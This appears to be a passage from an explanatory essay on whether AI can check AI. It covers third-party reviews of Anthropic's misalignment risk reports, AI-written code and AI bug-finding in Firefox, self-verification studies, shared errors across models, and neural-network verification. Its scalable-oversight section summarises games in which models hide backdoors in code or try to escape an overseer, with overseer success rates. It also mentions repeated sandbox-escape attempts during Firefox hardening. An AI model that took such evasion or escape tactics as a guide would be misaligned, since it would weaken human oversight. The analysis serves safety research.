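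METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had reviewed a similar report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). That record is good evidence against frequent failures, but much weaker evidence against rare ones or against harm that a model would attempt only in unusual circumstances.

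Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

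The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low will weaken as the models become more capable, so later upgrades will need stronger evidence than this one had.

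## Does AI bug-finding keep up with AI-written code?

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and to check it. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude also helps review code, run automated evaluations and audit safety, so a blind spot in the model can affect both the code and the checks on it.

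According to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026), Claude wrote less than a tenth of the code that Anthropic merged into its products in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The share was lower elsewhere. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, based on more than 30 million changes by 160,097 developers.

### More code, but not always a bigger system

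A 45-fold rise in contributions doesn't mean Anthropic's systems are 45 times as large or as complex. As Montoro points out, the prospectus never defines a contribution, which could be a single line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't specify how much of Claude's code is used without human changes. An engineer who has Claude rewrite a 1,000-line module 45 times contributes 45,000 lines, but the system stays the same size. Other contributions delete code or belong to experiments that nobody keeps.

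S, the size of the system in the formula T = c × Sᵏ / V, may therefore have grown much less than 45-fold. But if engineers use each of the 45 versions for a while, each version needs checking. The number of checks can then grow as fast as the number of contributions, even if S doesn't grow.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines written by 741%, but raised pull requests (proposed changes that others review before merging them) by only 65% and releases of new versions by 20%.

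Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the later stages, such as reviewing. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simplified version of their model with one stage, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two count equally, output is

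Y = ((X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Raising output further requires people to do more of the later work or AI to take over some of it. Review may not be the only limit on releases, though. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total use, so few people may have wanted some of the extra software.

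### A month of security fixes in Firefox

The best-documented advance in bug-finding comes from the web browser Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations that month to secure their software, found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 and roughly 37 that it fixed in other releases. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them.

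Some of the bugs had survived for 15 or 20 years. One that fuzzers had missed for years was in how Firefox handled tables. Firefox stored a number describing a table's layout in 16 bits, which can't hold a value above 65,535. A web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows could bypass the code meant to enforce that limit.

Mozilla had previously used models such as GPT-4 to look for bugs in risky parts of Firefox, but too many of the reports were false alarms. The newer system gives the model a file, tells it that there is a bug in that part of the code, and asks for a test case that triggers it. The model can run Firefox to test its guesses, and it drops those it can't reproduce. Brian Grinstead, one of the engineers, told TechRadar that there are "almost no false positives" among the results.

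A better model may not explain the whole jump, because Mozilla also built better tools and searched harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to separate these causes using public evidence. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw.

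Epoch AI had no bug-finding benchmark on which the best models still had room to improve, so it looked at vulnerabilities published by 21 organizations. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of model use at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. One startup reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this is only weak evidence that small models could find these flaws on their own.

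The results for curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, were also much more modest. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The head of the curl project saw no sign that Mythos Preview did better than the AI tools he had already used.

The ratio of real bugs to false alarms should fall as code gets cleaner. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 functions, catches 80% of the faulty ones, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound ones. If 100 functions are faulty, it reports 80 real bugs and 9 false ones. If only 5 are faulty, it reports 4 real bugs and about 10 false ones. The tool's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases, but most of its reports on the cleaner code are wrong, and somebody has to look into each one.

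Fixing the bugs also took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

### How well does AI review a change?

Mozilla plans to have its system scan each change as it enters the codebase, which should catch new bugs before they reach users. AI's results in reviewing changes have been less impressive than the Firefox results. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests that people had already reviewed. When the models saw only the changed lines, they caught between 15% and 31% of the issues the human reviewers flagged. All eight did worse when they also saw the contents of the changed files, and worse still with more of the surrounding code.

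That is a bad sign for checking large systems, where a reviewer often needs to know about code outside the change. But the test dates from March 2026, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models released later that year. The percentages also give a model no credit for finding real bugs that the people had missed. And Kumar supplied the surrounding code as fixed text, whereas Mozilla's system lets the model explore and run the program. Mozilla's system found one bug that depended on unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser.

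In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on pull requests written by AI agents and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The odds of a comment doing so rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. If the share were 6.5% in a codebase of 1,000 files, it would be about 8.6% in one with 10,000. Human-written pull requests showed a similar pattern.

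On this measure, the attention that reviewers pay to surrounding code grows far more slowly than the code itself. This could mean that the work of checking a change hardly depends on the size of the system, or that reviewers overlook more connections in a large codebase. Comments record only the connections that reviewers noticed, and counting them doesn't show how many faults were missed. Farrag's program also misses many references, perhaps more in some codebases than in others.

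The size of each change also matters. If all the extra lines in Demirer and colleagues' study had gone into pull requests, the average pull request would have been about five times as long. A reviewer who spent the same time on each pull request would then have about a fifth as much time per line.

### How good is AI-written code?

A weaker reviewer would matter less if AI wrote code with fewer faults than people do. The most useful comparison would be between the number of faults per thousand lines found after release in AI-written code and in human-written code that does similar jobs. Few organizations collect the data for this. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 22% said their organizations track defects that reach users, while 30% said their organizations track how many tokens their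 AI tools use.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects whether they would merge 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. METR still concluded that maintainers would reject many of the AI changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench, the benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to measure its progress. A self-improving system that accepted upgrades based on such a score could fill its own code with changes that maintainers would reject.

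Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correctness has become the minimum to expect of a model. They built a benchmark around the judgment of project maintainers, in which an agent must fix a real, difficult issue from an open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grade depends on tests the agent hasn't seen and on criteria written by a maintainer. The criteria include correct behavior, no damage to existing features, tidy code and respect for the project's conventions.

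A low grade on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the code has bugs, since a fix can lose marks for its style. But style and conventions matter for a system that has to keep changing its own code, because untidy code makes the next change harder to check. Lehman's second law describes this process.

### Surveys, and who paid for them

Software teams report that checking has fallen behind. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, describes a November study that concluded that verification "has not kept pace". Several other surveys suggest the same, but most of their funding came from companies that sell tools for checking or debugging code.

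CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey that Kerner reports. In it, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since adopting AI, 38% had seen reviews slow down, while 25% had seen them speed up. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. 47% said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote, although 74% always or usually have a person confirm what an AI reviewer flags. This confirmation can filter out false alarms, but it doesn't catch bugs that the AI reviewer misses.

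Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for a survey that found the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Sauce Labs, a testing company, surveyed 400 American executives and engineering leaders. Writing for the company, Albee (2026) says that verification lags far behind code generation.

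Some of the results are less alarming than the headlines. ITPro reports that in a survey by the code review company Sonar, fewer than half of developers said they review AI-written code before committing it, that is, recording it as part of their work. Yet 82% of respondents in the CodeRabbit survey said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Both can be true, because code is merged after it is committed. The testing company Tricentis told ITPro that 60% of organizations ship untested code, and three in ten blamed the volume of AI-written code. But 63% shipped untested code in 2025, so the share did not grow even as AI wrote more of the code.

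The gap in understanding worries me more than the delays, which extra reviewers or better tools can shorten. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a warning from Mozilla that codebases may "begin to surpass human comprehension". If that happened, people couldn't judge whether an AI reviewer had missed something important.

### How many bugs are left?

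None of these counts gives the number of bugs that remain. A team that fixes 423 bugs in a month may have removed nearly all the bugs in its code or only a small part of them. Mozilla says some bugs remain in Firefox, but it has no way to count them directly.

Suppose developers add g new bugs to a program each month, and checkers find and fix a fraction f of the bugs present. The total, B, stops changing when the fixes match the additions, so that f × B = g and

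B = g / f.

If g is 20 and f is 2%, the program settles at 1,000 bugs and the team fixes 20 a month. If a better model then raises f to 30%, the team fixes 300 bugs in the first month. Over the next year or so, the number of monthly fixes falls back toward 20, with about 67 bugs left. A steady 20 fixes a month could therefore mean 1,000 hidden bugs or 67, depending on how good the search is.

Mozilla's April figures look like the first month of such a change. Some of the bugs were very old, so the model was clearing a backlog. One month of figures therefore can't show whether bug-finding keeps up with new code. In the example, f rose 15-fold, so g could also rise 15-fold without leaving the program with more bugs than it started with. If g rose 45-fold, as Anthropic's output did, the total would settle at 3,000, three times the original number.

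AI-written code may have fewer bugs per line than that assumes. But f can't exceed 100%, while g has no upper limit, so a team whose output keeps growing must eventually prevent bugs as well as find them. Scanning changes before merging them and designing software better both lower g. After researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering certain shared objects in the browser's most trusted part, Mozilla froze those objects by default. Mozilla's records show that the AI tried the same kind of escape many times and that the frozen objects stopped it.

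Engineers can sometimes estimate B with a method called capture–recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two reviewers search the same program separately. One finds 40 bugs, the other finds 30, and 20 bugs appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40 bugs, or half. If the reviewers err independently, the second reviewer should have found about half of all the bugs too, so 30 is half of the total. In general,

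N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found, m is the number they share, and N is the estimated total. Here N is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different bugs, which leaves about 10.

The estimate is reliable only if the reviewers find bugs independently. If they searched different parts of the program, they would find few of the same bugs and the estimate would be too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen the reviewers' lists without adding much to the overlap.

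Using two copies of one model leads to the opposite and more dangerous error, because the copies tend to find the same bugs. Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Each copy has an 80% chance of finding any one of 50 easy bugs, and no chance of finding the other 50. On average, each copy finds 40 bugs, 32 of which the other also finds, so together they find 48. The formula estimates a total of 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 bugs, which suggests that 2 are left when there are 52.

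Running more copies doesn't help, because they will soon find all 50 easy bugs and the estimate will stay at 50. Random differences between runs make the copies look independent, even though they all miss the same hard bugs. Different models can also miss the same bugs if they learned from similar data, and so can a model and a human reviewer if some bugs are hard for everybody.

A better second reviewer is a method that fails for different reasons, such as fuzzing or attempting a proof. In the Anthropic project, a proof attempt exposed bugs that random testing had missed. Engineers can also plant bugs and see how many the reviewers find, but this works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones. A model that plants bugs for a copy of itself to find will probably choose ones it can recognize.

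## Do better models judge their own answers better?

An AI that reviews code can often run the program to check whether a suspected bug is real. But when it has to choose between two research plans, it can't run a quick test or use a proof checker, so it may have to rely on its own judgment alone.

The generation–verification gap measures how much a model's results improve when it filters its own answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When it judges those answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, leaving 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Filtering has therefore raised the share of right answers from 60% to 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points.

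Now suppose the model gets 90 of the 100 answers right and judges exactly as before. It accepts 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so 96% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is only 6 points. The judge is no worse, but there were only 10 points left to gain. Some researchers therefore use the relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. That measure rises from 55% to 64%, even though the judging hasn't changed. To find out whether better models are better judges, researchers also have to look at how often the models accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

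### Early failures

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many of the wrong options looked plausible, and being asked to review its answer seems to have pushed the model to switch to one.

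Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues point out that those experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems whose answers an ordinary program can easily check. In one, GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a color. It succeeded in 16% of cases on its first attempt, but in only 2% when it judged and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. When it judged 500 proposed colorings, it accepted only 4% of the correct ones (5 of 118) and 7% of the wrong ones (25 of 382), so the colorings it accepted were slightly less likely to be correct than those it rejected.

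Self-checking also made GPT-4 worse at two of the other three tasks, but on a block-stacking puzzle it raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. With a reliable program checking its answers and up to 25 guesses per problem, GPT-4 solved 44% of the coloring problems and 72% of the block-stacking ones. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but a language model won't necessarily check it correctly.

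GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods, including some that use outside feedback, can improve accuracy on complex reasoning tasks but add little to models already trained to reason at length. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect of self-correction without outside feedback depends on the task.

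*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix. The stronger model's lower rate doesn't show that it is a worse judge of its own answers, because it avoided the easy mistakes that the weaker models made and then fixed.

### What changes as models grow

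*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap in several families of open models. They drew 128 answers to each question and had a model judge every one. On math problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers. Among the larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training, at least when the model explained its reasoning and gave a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

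Song and colleagues found that larger models were better judges. When they gave the same answers to different judges, larger judges produced larger gaps. The answers had to be the same because better answers alone could make the relative gap grow, as in the example above. When they kept the same judge but gave it answers from stronger models, the gap shrank.

On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap almost disappeared. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize the right answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering produced large gains, but only for the largest models. It raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to 26%.

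The researchers also trained models on the answers those models had accepted, then repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, the gap was close to zero regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the judge kept rejecting unusual but correct answers. This is discouraging for a system that relies only on its own judgment to improve, though these models could not run experiments or collect new data.

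*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models, including newer ones trained to reason at length, on nine benchmarks. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges overall. But when judging their own answers, they were more likely than weaker models to accept a wrong one, and self-checking helped them no more. They did best when judging answers from other model families.

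Part of the reason is that newer models already check their work before they finish answering, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1–2% of answers from two older families.

The higher rate of false acceptances is more worrying. The errors that remain in a careful model's answer are the ones that look right to it. In the same experiments, judges accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own. Better models seem to be better judges in general, but this advantage is smallest when they judge their own answers.

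### Training a model to find its own faults

The models in these experiments had mostly learned to produce answers, not to criticize them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to both write and criticize mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Before this training, the proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

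The researchers built the verifier first. Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing faults, so the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether each reported fault was real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

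The proof writer then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. Its reward was

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and 0 if the model rates it perfect. The best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing.

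As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues used more computation to check them. They ran many checks on each new proof, had the model confirm any reported faults, and used the results to train the next verifier. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with those of experts.

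The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts, not the model, graded these proofs. Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 of its own checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

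Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence than passing 64 independent ones, because the same model runs every check and may miss the same error each time. If it does, the automatic scoring will mark a flawed proof as correct, and the next verifier will learn the same mistake.

Two papers support the finding that models can learn to check themselves. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to solutions from another model. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an untrained model that accepted 93% of its own right answers but also many wrong ones. Training made the models' approval more reliable, but it also made them reject somewhat more right answers.

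A model's size may matter less for judging answers than for solving problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% behind the leading ones in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and flawed proofs. But the smaller models gave contradictory verdicts more often and accepted more flawed proofs, which is the worse kind of error when a verifier decides whether to approve an upgrade. The wording of the prompt could affect accuracy more than model size did. One prompt cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because it made the model reject correct proofs.

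### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is a useful judge only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so 82% agreement is expected by chance. The paper's measure subtracts this chance agreement and also accounts for whether the models favor the same wrong option.

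Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

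*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In one extreme case, two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link between the models.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Question difficulty probably explains little, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

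Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

### When the judged system outgrows the judge

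A self-upgrading system has to judge a successor that may be more capable than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning.

They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability:

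| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time. It is more encouraging that better judges did better while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. The stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked but were no better at hiding them.

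These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then checks the next. Small upgrades are safer only if judging is easier than deceiving the judge, so that the overseer usually wins when both sides are equally able. If neither side has an advantage, an overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds about 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point stages lowers that to 6%, because each stage succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the overseer starts with a 400-point advantage in the game, one stage gives a 50% chance and two give 58%.

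The percentages deserve little weight because the models were acting out roles, Engels and colleagues extrapolated from fitted lines, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. A successor that isn't trying to deceive anyone should also be easier to judge than these opponents.

### Does self-improvement require self-knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the program that runs its own source code in a simulated computer, conjecture that lasting self-improvement without outside help requires this kind of introspection. The system would need a model of its own workings accurate enough to predict its behavior, find its errors and choose changes that correct them. If the model is less accurate than that, they expect errors to build up and progress to stall.

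A proof for a formal model shows that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite any part of itself must include a description of itself and a way to read and run that description. The proof doesn't show that the program's successive versions will get better, which also depends on how the program evaluates and chooses changes.

Zhang and colleagues base their evidence about current language models on a review of earlier experiments, whose results are mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Siyuan Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign of such privileged knowledge. A model's weights are also far too large for it to read as text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that today's models have only "quasi-introspection", but acknowledge that their theorems don't establish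 this.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds newer evidence that self-knowledge doesn't improve much with scale. Leading models were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general. But their predictions matched smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, and were just as accurate when the question didn't mention the model making the prediction.

The conjecture doesn't rule out improvement with outside help. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its scores without a complete model of itself, because each new version was tested on a benchmark. But if a system had to predict what an upgrade would do without an outside test, and knew only how AI systems usually behave, it would probably miss any fault specific to the new version.

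## Can learned weights be verified?

A system that can't trust its own judgment of a successor could try to prove something about the successor's weights instead. In one respect this is easier than proving things about ordinary software, because a neural network is a simple mathematical object. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. One very common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If v is the list of numbers from one layer, the next layer's list is

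max(0, W × v + b),

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, both set by training. Anyone who has these numbers has an exact description of the network.

The exact description does little to help predict what the network will do. The seL4 team could build its proof around functions and data structures designed for a purpose, but networks are massive and have "no semantically meaningful subcomponents", according to Daggitt's (2025) lecture slides on verifying them. In later slides, Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the proof assistant. Researchers therefore use specialized verifiers.

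### Two cases for every unit

A verifier can treat each ReLU unit as two cases. If the unit's total is positive, the unit outputs that total, and otherwise it outputs 0. Once the verifier has fixed a case for every unit, the network reduces to multiplication by constants and addition, and the verifier can use linear programming, a standard method, to quickly determine whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

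Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that even simple questions about such networks are NP-complete. One way to see why is that a network can imitate a logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit is enough to compute whether the clause "x, or y, or z" holds:

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z).

This equals 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. The network can add up the results for every clause, with extra units to ensure that each input is 0 or 1. The total can then reach the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that quickly found failing inputs in every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Proving that no input fails is the corresponding co-NP problem.

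Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues built a verifier that considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, and found that it could often ignore many of the units. They tested it on 45 networks of 300 units each, prototypes for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if it is close and on a collision course.

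### Passing ranges through the layers

Newer verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating a range for each unit, a method called bound propagation. Suppose a network has one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two ReLU units:

1. The first unit computes a = max(0, x), which lies between 0 and 1.
2. The second unit computes b = max(0, −x), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output is y = 2(a + b) − 1. Its lowest possible value is 2(0 + 0) − 1 = −1, and its highest is 2(1 + 1) − 1 = 3.

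The range from −1 to 3 is sound, because y never leaves it, but it is twice as wide as necessary. The two units can't both output 1, since x can't be positive and negative at once, and y never exceeds 1. The calculation ignored this connection between the units because it replaced each with a separate range.

The calculated upper limit gets looser if y is fed into another pair of units like the first, and so on. It rises from 3 to 7, then to 15, and reaches 2,047 after ten pairs, while the real output never exceeds 1. A verifier checking that the output stays below 2 would raise a false alarm.

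Better tools use straight lines that depend on x instead of fixed limits. In the example, a is never above (x + 1)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels out, so a + b and therefore y are at most 1, which is the true maximum of y. Bounds are rarely this exact in larger networks. At x = 0, the first line allows a to be as high as 0.5, although it is really 0, and some of this error usually carries into later layers.

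If the final range is too wide, the verifier can split the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit always outputs 0 and the first always outputs x, so even the simple ranges are exact. They are also exact for x between −1 and 0. A split removes the slack from one unit but doubles the number of cases, so the tools split only where necessary.

One pass with simple ranges takes about twice as long as running the network, so the time grows in proportion to the network's size. If a verifier had to split every unit, the time would grow exponentially. In practice, the time depends on how many splits a proof needs, which the number of weights doesn't determine.

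Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify because they also multiply uncertain numbers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe this branch of verification as still "at a very early stage". Suppose p and q both lie between −1 and 1. Their product never exceeds either p − q + 1 or q − p + 1. Which limit is tighter depends on p and q. At p = 1 and q = −1, the product is −1, the first limit is 3 and the second is −1. At p = −1 and q = 1, the two limits swap values. Keeping both limits for every product would give tighter ranges, but the number of limits to track would grow exponentially.

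Liu and colleagues rewrite the lower of two limits, A and B, as A − max(0, A − B). This is a ReLU expression, so they can apply methods that already work for ordinary networks. This approach gave more precise results on most of their 1,400 test problems, but the problems involved only small models that classify the sentiment of a text.

### What the best tools can prove

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics chips. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving that the requirement held or by finding an input that broke it.

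| Networks | Number of weights | Requirement | Questions the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice throughout a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
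| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The first row shows how much the tools have improved since 2017. Some of the aircraft questions originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

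The winner did better on the VGG-16 network than on the vision transformers, although VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights. This doesn't mean that larger networks are easier to verify, because the organizers of the transformer test had removed the images that a basic method could handle. The difficulty also depends on the type of network and on how much its input may change.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the test excluded images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that approved everything would get the same score. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. Its transformer results may still be right, but this test can't confirm them.

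Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. If a system relies on a verifier that sometimes approves bad networks, it could install a bad upgrade. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check. Even with such proofs, an output very close to a limit may fall on the wrong side of it, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while real networks round theirs.

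AI is already helping people build these tools faster. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### From stable labels to honest answers

Most of these requirements are local, meaning that they concern the neighborhood of one particular input. If f(x) is the label a network gives to an image x, the usual requirement is

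f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most ε.

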